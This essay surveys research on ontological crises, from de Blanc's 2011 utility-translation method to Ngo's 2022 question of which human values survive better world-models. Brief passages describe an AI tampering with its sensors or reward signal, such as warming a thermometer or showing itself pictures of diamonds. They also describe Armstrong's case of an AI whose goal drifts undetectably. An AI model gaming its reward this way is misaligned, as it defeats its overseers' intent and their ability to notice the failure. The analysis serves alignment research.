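# Richard Ngo's Question: Which Values Are Stable Under Ontology Shifts?

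## Moving a goal into a new model of the world (2011)

In July 2022 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked, in *Which values are stable under ontology shifts?*, which human values would still make sense to minds that understood the world far better than people do now. Ngo tentatively answered that probably not many would. An older, narrower version of the question concerns artificial agents. If a machine has a goal written in terms of one picture of the world, and then learns a better picture, what should it now try to do? Peter de Blanc set out that problem in 2011 in a short paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, and Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, credits de Blanc with defining it first.

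In this literature, an *ontology* is the set of concepts an agent uses to describe and predict the world, and an *ontology shift* is a change in those concepts. (Philosophers also use "ontology" for the study of what exists, while computer scientists, as Pärnpuu points out, use it for the way a particular system represents reality.) A *utility function* assigns each possible state of the world a number for how good it is for the agent. A *terminal value* is something the agent values for its own sake, while an *instrumental value* matters only for what it leads to.

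Suppose someone likes warmth for its own sake, not just because it keeps the pipes from freezing. Warmth is then a terminal value, and a crude utility function might give 1 to every state of the world in which the room is warm and 0 to the rest. Then the person learns that heat is just the disordered motion of particles. This is an ontology shift, because the person's model of the world used to treat heat as a basic ingredient and now treats particles that way. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, argues that this kind of shift does no harm, because the moving particles are the heat, and warm water has as much of it as before.

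Other shifts go less smoothly. *Ontological Crisis*, a glossary entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that goals built on that faith have become obsolete, or even nonsense. De Blanc uses the term *ontological crisis* for any agent whose goal is not well defined in its new ontology. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a slightly different case, in which the objects we value are missing from the better model altogether. The difference matters because a goal can be undefined in the new ontology either when nobody has translated it yet, as with warmth, or when there is nothing to translate it into.

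### An agent that keeps a region at one temperature

De Blanc assumes that programmers specify the goal by looking at the states in the agent's ontology and assigning each one a utility. They can do this only if they understand the ontology, which is easy if they designed it but may be hopeless if the agent learned it from experience. But an agent that could never replace its designers' concepts would not be very powerful. So de Blanc considers an agent that starts with concepts its programmers understand and later replaces them with better ones.

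In the example, an agent that models the world with classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. This goal is easy to write in classical terms, as a condition on how the atoms in the region move. When the agent switches to quantum physics, it no longer describes the world as a list of atoms with positions and velocities, but its old utility function still needs such a list as input. The agent can now predict the consequences of its actions better than before, but it has no way to rank them.

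Physicists define temperature in quantum physics without trouble. The agent's only difficulty is that its old rule does not apply to its new states, and it has no procedure for making a rule that does. De Blanc tries to supply that procedure in his paper.

### Why not define the goal over sensor readings?

An easy way to avoid the crisis is to define the agent's utility function over its sensory inputs. The agent's camera delivers the same kind of signal however often the agent revises its model of physics, so the utility function stays well defined. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an agent with unlimited computing power, works this way. At each step it receives an observation and a reward number, and it picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward.

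De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about what it does to its surroundings, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that, which the agent may learn to manipulate. If the temperature-keeper's goal were about its thermometer, it could warm the thermometer and leave the room cold. A later article, *ontology identification*, raises the same objection. If AIXI had the goal of seeing diamonds, it could achieve it by taking control of its webcam and showing itself pictures of diamonds.

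Later in 2011, *Model-based Utility Functions* gave the objection some mathematical support. Its agent first learns a model of its environment, then switches to a "mature" utility function that refers to a variable inside the model rather than to observations. In the worked example, the agent can tamper with its observations but provably will not. This is a reason to give agents goals about the world, but anyone who does so faces the translation problem.

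### The method

De Blanc works with finite-state models, in which the environment is always in one of a fixed list of states. For each action x, the model has a transition matrix T(x), whose column j gives the probability of each next state if the agent performs x in state j. The model also has an output matrix A, whose column j gives the probability of each sensor reading in state j. The old model's matrices are T₀ and A₀, and the new model's are T₁ and A₁. The old utility function U₀ is a row of numbers, one for each old state.

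What the agent needs is a map φ from new states to old ones. The direction may look backwards, but the agent has to evaluate new states, and old states are the only ones with utilities attached. The map is stochastic: it can send a new state to a mixture, say 70% one old state and 30% another. Each column of φ is therefore a probability distribution over old states. The new utility of a state is the average of the old utilities, weighted by that distribution:

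U₁ = U₀φ

All the difficulty lies in choosing φ. De Blanc has three desiderata:

- φ should depend only on the structure of the two models, and not on how anyone has labelled the states.
- If the models are isomorphic, meaning that they have the same structure under different labels, φ should be an isomorphism.
- If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be one.

To turn this into a calculation, de Blanc adds a second map ψ, from old states to new ones, and borrows the idea of bisimulation from computer science, where two systems are bisimilar if each can match the other's behaviour step for step. Start in some new state. Translate it into the old model with φ, perform the action there, and translate the result back with ψ. If the maps are good, the outcome should be about the same as performing the action in the new model directly. The same should hold starting from an old state, and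 the sensor readings should agree as well:

ψT₀(x)φ ≈ T₁(x)  and  φT₁(x)ψ ≈ T₀(x), for every action x

A₀φ ≈ A₁  and  A₁ψ ≈ A₀

Exact equality is usually out of reach, so de Blanc looks for the φ and ψ with the smallest total mismatch. The measure of mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard quantity that is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as one becomes a worse stand-in for the other. With D for this divergence, added up over the columns of a matrix, the quantity to minimize is

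Σₓ [ D(T₁(x), ψT₀(x)φ) + D(T₀(x), φT₁(x)ψ) ] + D(A₁, A₀φ) + D(A₀, A₁ψ)

The search is by hill climbing: start from random maps, make small changes, and keep those that reduce the total.

The exact case, which the pseudonymous writer niplav later worked out in *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, shows some of the method's benefits. Suppose T₁(x) equals ψT₀(x)φ exactly, and suppose that going from the old model to the new and back loses nothing, so that φψ is the identity matrix. Performing x twice in the new model is then ψT₀(x)φψT₀(x)φ, which simplifies to ψT₀(x)²φ because the φψ in the middle drops out. The same happens for any number of repetitions k, so applying the new utility U₀φ gives U₀T₀(x)ᵏφ. Repeating an action therefore has exactly the same value as in the old model, once φ has translated the agent's starting position. The agent can work out which new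 states correspond to which old ones from the behaviour of the two models, without being told.

### A corridor with one more cell

De Blanc's worked example is a corridor. The agent at first believes that it has four cells, and then adopts a model with five. There is no exact match, since the walk from the left end to the right end takes three steps in the old model and four in the new. The search gives this φ, with a column for each new cell:

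| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.504 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the agent's goal was to be at the right end, then U₀ = (0, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying U₀ by φ gives the bottom row of φ, so the new utility function is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The agent still wants to be at the right end, which is surely what its programmers would want.

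The paper does not try a goal in an interior cell, but the same matrix can be applied to one. An agent that wanted to be in the third of the four cells has U₀ = (0, 0, 1, 0), and its new utility function is (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0). The goal is now spread over two cells, with full value on the fourth and about half on the middle one.

The old third cell was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the longer corridor, the middle cell is two steps from the left end and the fourth cell is one step from the right end, so "the third cell" in the old ontology could correspond to either. The method gives full credit to one reading and half credit to the other, though the original goal gave no reason to prefer either.

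The blur hardly matters if the agent can walk wherever it likes, since it will go to the fourth cell and stay there. But it matters if the agent must choose between the middle cell for certain and a gamble between the fourth cell and a worthless one. The agent will then take the middle cell whenever its chance of reaching the fourth is below 49.6%. An agent whose programmers had meant "one step from the right end" would always gamble. So the translation has settled a question about values that the old utility function left open, based on how the corridor behaves.

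### Objections to the method

De Blanc admits that the criterion is ad hoc. It meets the desiderata in the example, but no deeper principle singles it out. The published φ is the best of ten hill-climbing runs, so a better one could exist. The method is also intractable for large models. A world with thirty yes-or-no features has about a billion states, and a map between two such models has about 10¹⁸ entries. The article *ontology identification* states that no candidate formula exists for what it calls utility rebinding, so it evidently does not count De Blanc's criterion as one.

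To these limits niplav adds that the paper never fully defines its finite-state models or spells out the algorithm, which makes its running time hard to judge. There is also a kind of preference that the setting cannot express. If utility attaches to states and simply adds up over time, two histories that visit the same states in a different order come out equal, so an agent cannot prefer to reach a good state sooner. (Discounting later rewards would repair that particular case.)

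Thomas Colthurst (2013) liked the premise of the paper but had two quibbles, one small and one big. The small one is that φ should be given rather than constructed, because evidence strong enough to make a scientist adopt a new ontology usually brings a translation with it. Special relativity, for example, restricted velocities to below the speed of light and also supplied rules for combining them. This seems right about human physics, where people invent the new theory with the old one in view. It is less convincing for a machine that has learned a model nobody can read. Inferring φ from behaviour alone, which niplav counts as an advantage of the method, would be most useful in that case.

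The main quibble is that U₀φ probably isn't the utility function the agent wants. Colthurst imagines a line with positions 0 to 9, on which higher is better. The agent then discovers that there are really a hundred positions, 0 to 99, with each old position covering ten new ones. Composing the old utility with the map gives a staircase, where positions 30 to 39 are all worth 3 and position 40 is worth 4. The agent would surely prefer a smooth slope, with position x worth x/10.

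A commenter replied that φ is stochastic in de Blanc's paper, so the new utility is an average and need not jump. If the four old cells of the corridor have utilities 1, 2, 3 and 4, the published φ gives the new cells utilities 1, 2, 2.496, 3 and 4. There is no flat step in the middle, as there would be if φ mapped the middle cell wholly to one old cell. The utilities still rise unevenly, by one unit at each end and about half a unit at each step in the middle, whereas a straight line would rise by 0.75 each time. The reply is correct that the staircase is not inevitable, but it doesn't show that the averages are the ones the agent would want.

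Colthurst's own proposal is to start with a prior over utility functions and pick the most probable one that meets an averaging condition. The average utility of all the new states that map to a given old state must equal the old state's utility. (The slope x/10 misses this condition by a constant 0.45, which changes no decision.) The prior would favour functions that are smooth, symmetrical and simple. Colthurst calls these preferences "meta-preferences" but concedes that naming them does not explain how to construct them. The designer simply has to choose some of them. If a robot is risk-averse about one resource and then discovers another, its old goal does not determine whether it should be risk-averse about the new one. Colthurst thinks people are no better equipped, because evolution gave them "eat sugar" and "fear spiders" but no adequate meta-preferences for translating either into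 a utility function over quantum wave-functions.

### A translation that cannot fail

Colthurst and de Blanc disagree about which translation is best, but both assume there should be one. De Blanc's method always produces a translation, because each column of φ must add up to 1, which gives every new state a weighted average of old utilities, however poor the match. Two models with nothing in common would still yield a φ and a new utility function. A large total divergence would be a sign that something had gone wrong, but the method has no threshold for rejecting a translation. If a believer whose goal was to please God lost their faith, the procedure would turn that goal into a ranking of godless states by how closely each one behaves like a state in which God was pleased.

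Other formal treatments allow for the possibility that a goal matches nothing in the new model. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, the description of what the agent values may fail to match any variable in the model it learns. Pärnpuu's example is a system with the goal of finding someone's sister, when that person has no sister. As an alternative to de Blanc's method, niplav proposes carrying each old option over to the new ontology with weights. These may add up to less than one if the old concept was partly confused, or to zero if the thing turns out not to exist. A drawback is that someone has to supply the weights, whereas de Blanc's agent works out its own map.

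De Blanc ends the paper by observing that humans face ontological crises too, and suggests finding out how people reinterpret their values when this happens, to help build agents that serve those values. Stuart Armstrong soon took up the question of what an agent might do if its translation went wrong. But a translation that succeeds by de Blanc's standard can still carry over a goal that the agent would have dropped had it understood the world better from the start. De Blanc's method has no test for that, and Ngo's question is about whether a concept deserves to survive.

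## When the translation is unclear or fails (2012 to May 2022)

De Blanc mentioned ontological crises in humans only in closing. Wei Dai discussed them in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) and came to doubt that people have any good way to translate their values. Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world consists of everyday objects, and its utility function takes a list of those objects as input. A prankster then replaces the model with one based on modern particle physics. The utility function receives particles instead of coins and sofas and returns an error, which crashes the robot.

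Dai thinks people are in a similar position. Our everyday models sort the world into Self, Other People and Dumb Matter, and our values take these as inputs. Someone's pain works like a label on that person. A human can be selfish just by treating the thing labelled "self" differently from everything else. An AI that modelled the world as particles would need a detailed description of which particles make it up.

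Dai suggests that people can learn physics without breaking down because they keep their old model and values, and use physics only in the few cases where it predicts better. So nobody has had to decide which patterns of particles count as pain, or as oneself. Dai doubts that this can continue in a future where minds are copied in vast numbers or merge into groups without clear boundaries.

A translation should be principled, since many people dislike arbitrariness in morality. But evolution built the human world-model piecemeal, and there may be no principled way to translate values from it into the terms of physics. Dai asked what is wrong with supposing that no solution exists. A commenter answered that the problem has too many solutions. If we require only that the robot still collect coins in houses like its owner's, countless utility functions over particles meet the requirement. The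 two worries are compatible, because many translations can fit all the old cases without any being better justified than the rest.

Dai also denies that losing faith in God, the example in LessWrong's glossary, is much of a crisis, because the new world is just the believer's world with the number of gods set to zero. A commenter objected that this is an enormous change for someone who ranks avoiding God's displeasure above everything else, since they would now have to make every decision based on considerations that had never been decisive before. Dai doubted that anyone has such values, since religious people often break what they take to be God's commands. Dai may be right about most believers, but the objection shows that a small change of model can badly disrupt a person's values if most of them depend on the part that was removed.

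### Armstrong on failures and splinters

*Ontological Crises* (2018) points out that in the examples used in writing about AI, it tends to be fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, had given a less obvious example on LessWrong in October 2011. In his example, an AI with the goal of maximizing pleasure over time learns relativity. Armstrong suggests that, depending on how its goal carries over, the AI might accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light or forbid them to move.

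Relativity makes both outcomes possible because a moving clock runs slow. If someone travels at 99.5% of the speed of light relative to the AI, one hour of happiness by the traveller's clock lasts about ten hours by the AI's. An AI that measures the duration of pleasure by its own clock will want happy people to travel fast. An AI that counts the hours people live through before some fixed date will want them to stay put, since travellers live through fewer. The old goal doesn't specify which clock to use because it was defined in terms of a single time shared by everyone.

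Armstrong ranked failed translations by how dangerous they would be. An AI that could no longer make sense of the world would be harmless, but this is very unlikely, since the AI's own discoveries probably caused the crisis. An AI with a utility function so scrambled that no action affected its score would probably do nothing. (Commenters objected that if the AI saw even a tiny chance of affecting the score, it would have a reason to gather resources.) A scrambled function that did respond to the AI's actions would be far worse, though the AI might behave oddly enough for people to notice. Armstrong thought the most dangerous case was a function that resembled the old one with a lot of noise added, because the change would be hard to detect.

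Armstrong's later work concerns single steps from one imperfect model to the next, without assuming a perfect model at the end. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Armstrong uses "model splintering" for the breakdown of the concepts behind a goal, and "concept extrapolation" for the work of extending those concepts to the new model. Some concepts have one successor. For example, physicists' current concept of energy differs slightly from the one they had before relativity, but is continuous with it. Temperature has at least two successors, a quantity in physics and the way hot and cold feel.

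This complicates the easy case of the person who likes warmth. Heat is the motion of particles, but someone with a fever can shiver in a warm room. If the person valued the feeling all along, translating their value into particle motion preserved the wrong thing. Their old concept of warmth didn't need to separate the heat from the feeling as long as warm rooms felt warm.

Armstrong's worked case is a small image task. An AI learns from pictures of faces. Every smiling face has "happy" written on it, every unsmiling face has "sad", and the AI gets a reward for the happy ones. Later it gains the ability to change the text. Two rules fit everything it learned from, but they disagree about the new images:

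| Image | Reward if the face matters | Reward if the text matters |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling, "happy" | 1 | 1 |
| Unsmiling, "sad" | 0 | 0 |
| Smiling, "sad" | 1 | 0 |
| Unsmiling, "happy" | 0 | 1 |

A mixture that gives half the reward for each feature also fits the first two rows, as does any other weighting that adds up to one.

In Armstrong's formal version, R is the old reward and q maps new descriptions back to old ones for situations the old model covered. A new reward R\* is a candidate if R\*(e) = R(q(e)) for each such situation e. The goal has splintered when several natural candidates disagree about other situations. Unlike de Blanc's φ, Armstrong's q can leave some new situations without an old counterpart, and so can show that the old goal does not determine a value there.

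An AI that notices the splintering should generate several candidates, and Armstrong thinks getting the right one onto the list is harder than picking it out. A picture has hundreds of features, down to the curve of each letter, and the AI can't try every combination. New unlabelled images help it narrow them down. If it sees smiling faces with "sad" written on them, it learns that expression and text are worth separating, while it can keep together features that still always occur together.

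Armstrong suggested on AXRP that an AI choosing between candidates could be conservative, and look for outcomes that do fairly well by all of them. Filan objected that all the evidence that someone wants a high bank balance also fits the hypothesis that they want it high only until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and low after that. No outcome then satisfies both candidates. Armstrong replied that an AI should ignore reversals that happen for no reason, as scientists do when they generalize from data, and that people's preferences about their own preferences also count against such reversals. This seems sensible, but it brings back Colthurst's problem of where these meta-preferences come from. Armstrong doesn't claim that there is a true essence of human value, and regards how well extrapolation works as largely an experimental question.

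### Are some goals more stable than others?

Armstrong's candidates all assume that the goal has some counterpart in the new ontology. In *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016), William Gillis argues that some goals have none. He is replying to the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that an agent's intelligence and its final goals are independent. Gillis points out that some utility functions do not map coherently onto the physics of our universe, and that an agent with one of these would not achieve its aims or even function well as a mind. Even where a mind with a certain goal is possible, it may not be stable.

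Gillis thinks humans handle ontological crises well because they have no single, fixed utility function. A person's mind is more like a crowd of slightly different selves, such as the one who has just woken up and the one who goes for a walk in the evening. Each tries to make sense of the new picture of the world in its own way, some get further than others, and the results merge. Values shift in the process. If this is the only way through a crisis, then any mind capable of pioneering science must be open to changes in its values. An AI that could take over the world would need such science, so it could not keep a rigid goal like making paperclips.

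The argument depends on that "if". AIXI is a counterexample, since its goal is defined over a reward signal and never has to change when AIXI revises its physics. Paperclips are also an odd example, since the concept of a paperclip survives the discovery of atoms as easily as the concept of warmth does. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower form of the orthogonality thesis and argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. That is compatible with Gillis's more modest point that an agent may be able to have goals that it can't keep as it learns. Gillis also concedes that the values an AI drifted into might be just as alien as paperclips.

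In a forum discussion, another writer took nearly the opposite view of people, arguing that most crises leave their core values unchanged. On this view, the core values are feelings, such as feeling loved or despised, safe or threatened, competent or useless. The parts of the mind that produce these feelings start from simple patterns, such as a caregiver's smile, and learn more sophisticated ones. They must also be fairly well insulated from a person's other beliefs, because it would be dangerous to be able to talk oneself into feeling loved by people who were planning a murder. People adopt ontologies to predict how to get more of the good feelings, so a new ontology changes the predictions but not the feelings. The writer allowed one exception, for people who examine their own minds closely enough to challenge the assumptions behind the feelings.

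This would explain why so few people have a crisis when they learn physics. But it has the same drawback as defining an AI's goal over its sensors. Someone who wanted only to feel loved should be content with a perfect deception, and many people would not be. A parent who wants a child to flourish after the parent's death wants something the parent will never feel, and values like that still need a translation. Feelings are also easy to identify only from the inside. Anyone who wanted to protect other people's feelings in a world of copied and merged minds would face Dai's question of which physical patterns are feelings.

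### Do values converge as understanding improves?

In May 2022, two months before the post on stable values, Ngo published *Science-informed normativity*, an essay on moral realism, the view that there are objective facts about what is moral. Philosophers usually ask whether such facts exist, but Ngo proposes asking how much people's values would converge or diverge as their ontologies improved. An ontology improves when it shifts to concepts that give a better understanding of the world, as when the explanation of disease shifted from curses to miasmas to bacteria. Ngo leaves the exact criterion for improvement to philosophers of science.

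At what Ngo calls the moral realist end of the spectrum, people who start with very different values end up with similar ones, perhaps because their values turn out to concern different aspects of the same thing. At the anti-realist end, people who start with nearly the same values end up far apart. Ngo had defended a position near the anti-realist end before, and in *Arguments for moral indefinability* saw no principled reason why anyone should be able to complete ethics.

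Ngo's example of convergence starts with an egoist, who cares only about their own pleasure, and a utilitarian, who cares about everyone's. Both accept the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree. The utilitarian has little to change, because they never cared whose pleasure it was. But the egoist no longer has a concept of one future self and, if reasonable, will start to care somewhat about people who are "partially them". The egoist used to give these people no weight, so the two sets of values may now be closer.

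The egoist and the utilitarian need not end up closer, though. Suppose the egoist used to give full weight to their own pleasure forty years from now, but now decides that the person living then will be only 40% them. The utilitarian still gives that person full weight, so the two now disagree about how much that person's pleasure matters. Whether they are closer overall depends on how much concern the egoist gains for others and loses for their own later years. Ngo says only that they might end up closer, and offers the example as an illustration.

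In the example of divergence, two people believe that they must not coerce others, and make real sacrifices for this. They come to see themselves as made up of subagents that care about different things, such as career, relationships and morality. They then have to decide whether it is coercion when the moral subagent uses guilt to pressure the others. One decides that only coercion of other people counts, and carries on as before. The other decides that internal coercion is wrong too, and lets the moral subagent impose itself less, which could well mean fewer sacrifices for other people. In Armstrong's terms, their concept of coercion has splintered. The two resulting versions agree on every case the two people had considered before, and neither person has made a mistake.

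A shift in decision theory moved Ngo towards realism. Causal decision theory has an agent consider what its own choice will cause, while functional decision theory has it treat its choice as the output of a function that other agents may also be running. Suppose two copies of a selfish program can each give up $1 so that the other gets $3. A causal reasoner keeps the dollar, because giving it away brings nothing back. A functional reasoner, though just as selfish, gives the dollar away as an altruist would, because the other copy will do the same and both will end up $2 ahead.

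Ngo calls this surprising and persuasive, though he grants that the theory is incomplete. But while the selfish program now behaves more like an altruist, its only terminal value is still its own money, and this reasoning gives it no motive to help someone whose choices have no connection with its own. Ngo does speculate, however, that some versions of the theory lead agents to act altruistically even towards those who could never return the favour.

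### What counts as a reasonable translation?

All of this depends on people reformulating their values in a "reasonable" way. Otherwise the spectrum collapses, because people could translate their values into anything they like. For example, a person could pretend to have the old ontology and act on the old values. Some translations look plainly irrational, such as saying that souls are not a meaningful concept while still valuing people's souls. But if there have to be objective facts about what is rational, Ngo has explained realism about values by assuming realism about rationality.

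Ngo answers by treating standards of rationality the same way as moral values. We start with the standards we have, which use concepts like "belief" and "decision", and those concepts improve too. For instance, psychologists who distinguish conscious from unconscious processing have shown that beliefs are not all of one kind. We then carry our standards over to the better concepts, balancing what is reasonable by the old standards against what is reasonable by the new ones. If people's standards strongly converge as this continues, we can define "reasonable" by how close something comes to the conception they converge on. If the standards strongly diverge, Ngo accepts that anything goes.

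Ngo is more optimistic about convergence in rationality than in morality, because results in probability theory, game theory and related fields increasingly constrain what a rational agent can do. Some of these results concern bets that an irrational agent is bound to lose. Ngo still expects that no complete account of rationality is possible.

The proposal removes the need to define "reasonable" in advance, but some circularity remains. Ngo's rule for carrying standards over is itself a standard, and it doesn't specify how much weight to give the old standards against the new ones. This would not matter if almost any weighting led to the same place, but nobody has shown that. Not every starting point can converge, since a person whose only standard is never to revise their standards will always meet it. Ngo seems to accept this, and suggests asking how large a set of starting commitments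 does converge. So the essay gives a meaning for "reasonable" that would work if standards converged, but no way yet to find out whether they do. If they don't, there is no agreed way to place moral values on the spectrum either.

Some philosophers would also deny that moral realism is about convergence. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* points out that a realist and an anti-realist could agree that all humans would reach the same ideals after enough reflection and still disagree about whether those ideals were the moral truth. The post treats that disagreement as having no practical consequences, which is a reason to prefer Ngo's question.

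But convergence doesn't guarantee that anything people now care about will last. Two believers who serve rival gods have opposed values. If both lose their faith, the conflict disappears, but only because neither still believes in a god to serve.

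## Ngo's July 2022 argument about human values

In his short post on stable values, Ngo asks whether the things people care about will last, a question the essay on convergence left open. He presents the post as a rough argument and begins by asking when someone who gives up money is making a mistake.

### Losing money or spending it

A *coherence argument* is an attempt to show that an agent that does not maximize expected utility (the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) will make choices that are certain to leave it worse off. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of someone whose preferences among cities run in a circle. This person will pay for a taxi from each city to the one they like better, and end up back where they started with less money. The argument doesn't determine which city they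 should like best, since any ranking from best to worst avoids the circle, and even three cities can be ranked in six ways.

Ngo sees no principled difference between predictably losing money, which we call incoherent, and predictably spending it on something we value. The traveller is wasting money if an outcome consists only of a location and a bank balance, but if it also includes the taxi rides, the traveller may be paying for something they like. The choice of what to include in an outcome looks fairly arbitrary.

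A betting example shows the same thing with numbers. Suppose someone sells two tickets on one toss of a fair coin, at 45 each. One pays 100 on heads and the other pays 100 on tails.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Buy neither | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the heads ticket | +55 | −45 |
| Buy the tails ticket | −45 | +55 |
| Buy both | +10 | +10 |

A person might turn down one ticket out of ordinary caution, but turning down both gives up a sure 10. That is incoherent if outcomes are just sums of money, because buying both tickets is better however the coin lands. But the person's choices also fit a description in which outcomes include whether they gambled. Under that description, they coherently gave up 10 to avoid gambling, so avoiding it is worth at least that much to them.

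The best-known coherence arguments use a "Dutch book", a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that these arguments assume a person's degrees of belief make certain bets acceptable, and that some versions also assume the person will take those bets. Someone who never bets doesn't meet the second assumption, so they can't lose money to a bookmaker and only miss out on sure gains.

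The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacks coherence arguments more directly in *There are no coherence theorems*. He argues that the theorems people cite show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms will act as if it maximizes expected utility. In his view, they don't show that an agent that violates an axiom will follow a dominated strategy, which is one that is worse by the agent's own preferences than another available strategy.

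Thornley focuses on the axiom of completeness, which requires an agent to either prefer one of two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Someone might be unable to rank a career in law against one in music, even when the law firm offers slightly more money. They might then swap the better-paid law job for the music job, and the music job for the worse-paid law job, ending up with less than they started with. They can avoid this sure loss, while keeping their preferences incomplete, by never taking an option that is worse than one they have already turned down.

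Commenters replied that the theorems exist and concern a kind of coherence, and that completeness is a reasonable thing to expect of a powerful agent. Thornley's criticism only partly weakens Ngo's argument, because Ngo brings up the theorems mainly to show how much depends on the choice of outcomes, which someone who doubts the theorems can also accept. The criticism does mean that the threat of sure losses can't give much support to the rest of the argument. If people should give up a value like "not betting", the reason has to be something about the concept of betting.

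### Is everything a bet?

Ngo argues that an ontology with a sophisticated understanding of uncertainty has no fundamental category of betting, because every action under uncertainty is a kind of bet. Someone who accepts a job is betting that the company will survive, and someone who crosses the road is betting that the oncoming car's brakes work. *Science-informed normativity* had already used this point against an agent that tries to escape Dutch books by refusing to deal with bookmakers. Once the agent understands that all its uncertain decisions are bets, it has to be much more unreasonable to keep refusing.

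A commenter objected that betting is a coherent category because it involves high risk and high reward, while buying groceries involves very low risk and moderate reward. By this standard, investing in a startup is a bet, but getting out of bed is not. A person can therefore oppose betting and favour buying groceries without confusion.

The commenter is right that people can tell the two apart. Ngo claims only that the category isn't fundamental, but that seems too weak to settle anything, because friendship isn't a fundamental category of physics either and people still value it. A better ontology does put pressure on the value in another way, because the person has to say why they objected to betting. If they dislike risk, they should buy both tickets, since the pair carries none. If they dislike profiting from someone else's loss, they can keep refusing and accept the cost of 10. The old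 value covered both objections because ordinary bets involve both risk and an opponent, and neither objection depends on a confused concept.

### Copied minds and designed preferences

After the betting example, Ngo asks which human values would fit naturally into much more sophisticated ontologies, and worries that not many would. For example, he expects our present concepts of identity and personal survival to seem very strange in a world where people could easily copy minds. Suppose a translator could copy herself each morning, have each version earn 300 during the day, and delete one in the evening. If she refuses because she considers deletion death, she gives up 300 a day. Like the person with the tickets, she is either losing money or spending it on something she values.

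Derek Parfit makes the philosophical case against her refusal. Moore and Gottlieb, in *Never forget where you came from*, summarize two of his thought experiments. In the Combined Spectrum, surgeons replace more and more of a person's body and mind with someone else's. Somewhere in the middle, whether the result is still the same person becomes an empty question. In the Branch Line case, a machine makes a replica of someone who is about to die. The replica is a different person, but the original has as much reason for special concern about the replica's future as about their own. Parfit concludes that personal identity is not what matters.

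If the translator accepts this, her concern for survival has a fairly clear successor, since she can still care that her memories and plans will carry on in whichever version remains. Deleting the other version would destroy one day's experiences, which is closer to forgetting a day than to dying. On this reading, the example is less bleak than Ngo suggests. She still has other reasons to refuse. A commenter on the post argued that even if copies cost nothing to make, someone who cares about people very like themselves has reason to object, because the copies might end up as slave labour. The translator could entirely reject the view of Parfit's old-fashioned opponent and still object to treating a version of herself that way.

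Preference satisfaction is harder to rescue. Many people think it is good for people to get what they want. But if engineers can design minds with any preferences, they could create trillions of minds that each want only for seven to be a prime number. These minds would be completely satisfied from their first moment, and satisfying them would take almost no resources. A view of what is good has something wrong with it if it counts creating them as a great achievement.

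In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss a related possibility. They recall the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gains more from any sacrifice than others lose by it, and argue that digital minds could vastly exceed humans in several ways that affect how much they would benefit, including population size. Such digital minds would have a serious claim on resources, whereas Ngo's trivially satisfied minds need almost none, so the two cases challenge the same value in opposite ways.

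One commenter thought it obvious that preference satisfaction should not involve creating beings of this kind. A natural way to rule this out is to count only the preferences of people who already exist. But the same technology could presumably edit existing people, and it will often be easier to change what someone wants than to give it to them. We could also exclude edited preferences, but upbringing and advertising change what people want too, so somebody has to decide which influences are acceptable. People could value preference satisfaction without deciding this as long as nobody could design a preference. A large part of the value will have to be made up later, though this does not show that the value is meaningless.

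### Happiness and surprise

Ngo next suggests that a more sophisticated ontology might treat happiness as the result of positive *reward prediction errors*. This is an empirical premise, and the rest of the example depends on it. A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward someone gets and the reward they expected. These errors are central to theories of learning, because a positive error makes a learner more likely to repeat what it just did. If the premise is right, happiness would conflict with having accurate beliefs, since a person whose expectations are right on average has errors that average zero. They could keep the average above zero only by continually expecting too little. Happiness would also conflict with acting effectively. If the errors serve to update our behaviour, someone who deliberately triggers positive ones is training themselves to repeat whatever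 triggered them.

There is some experimental support for the premise. Robb Rutledge and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people choose repeatedly between a sure amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, the participants rated how happy they were at that moment. The researchers then fitted this equation to the ratings:

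happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

Here CR is the sure amount if the person chose it, EV is the gamble's average value if they chose the gamble, and RPE is the gamble's result minus EV. The sums run over all trials j up to the present one, t. The factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes older trials count for less, while the weights w vary from person to person. Recent expectations and prediction errors explained people's happiness, rather than their total earnings in the task. The pattern held among 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones.

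This result supports Ngo's argument less than it first appears to. If a person's expectations are accurate, the last term averages to zero, but the other terms remain. Good prospects still make a person happy when they know exactly how good those prospects are. So even in this model, accurate beliefs don't limit a person's happiness to the baseline w₀.

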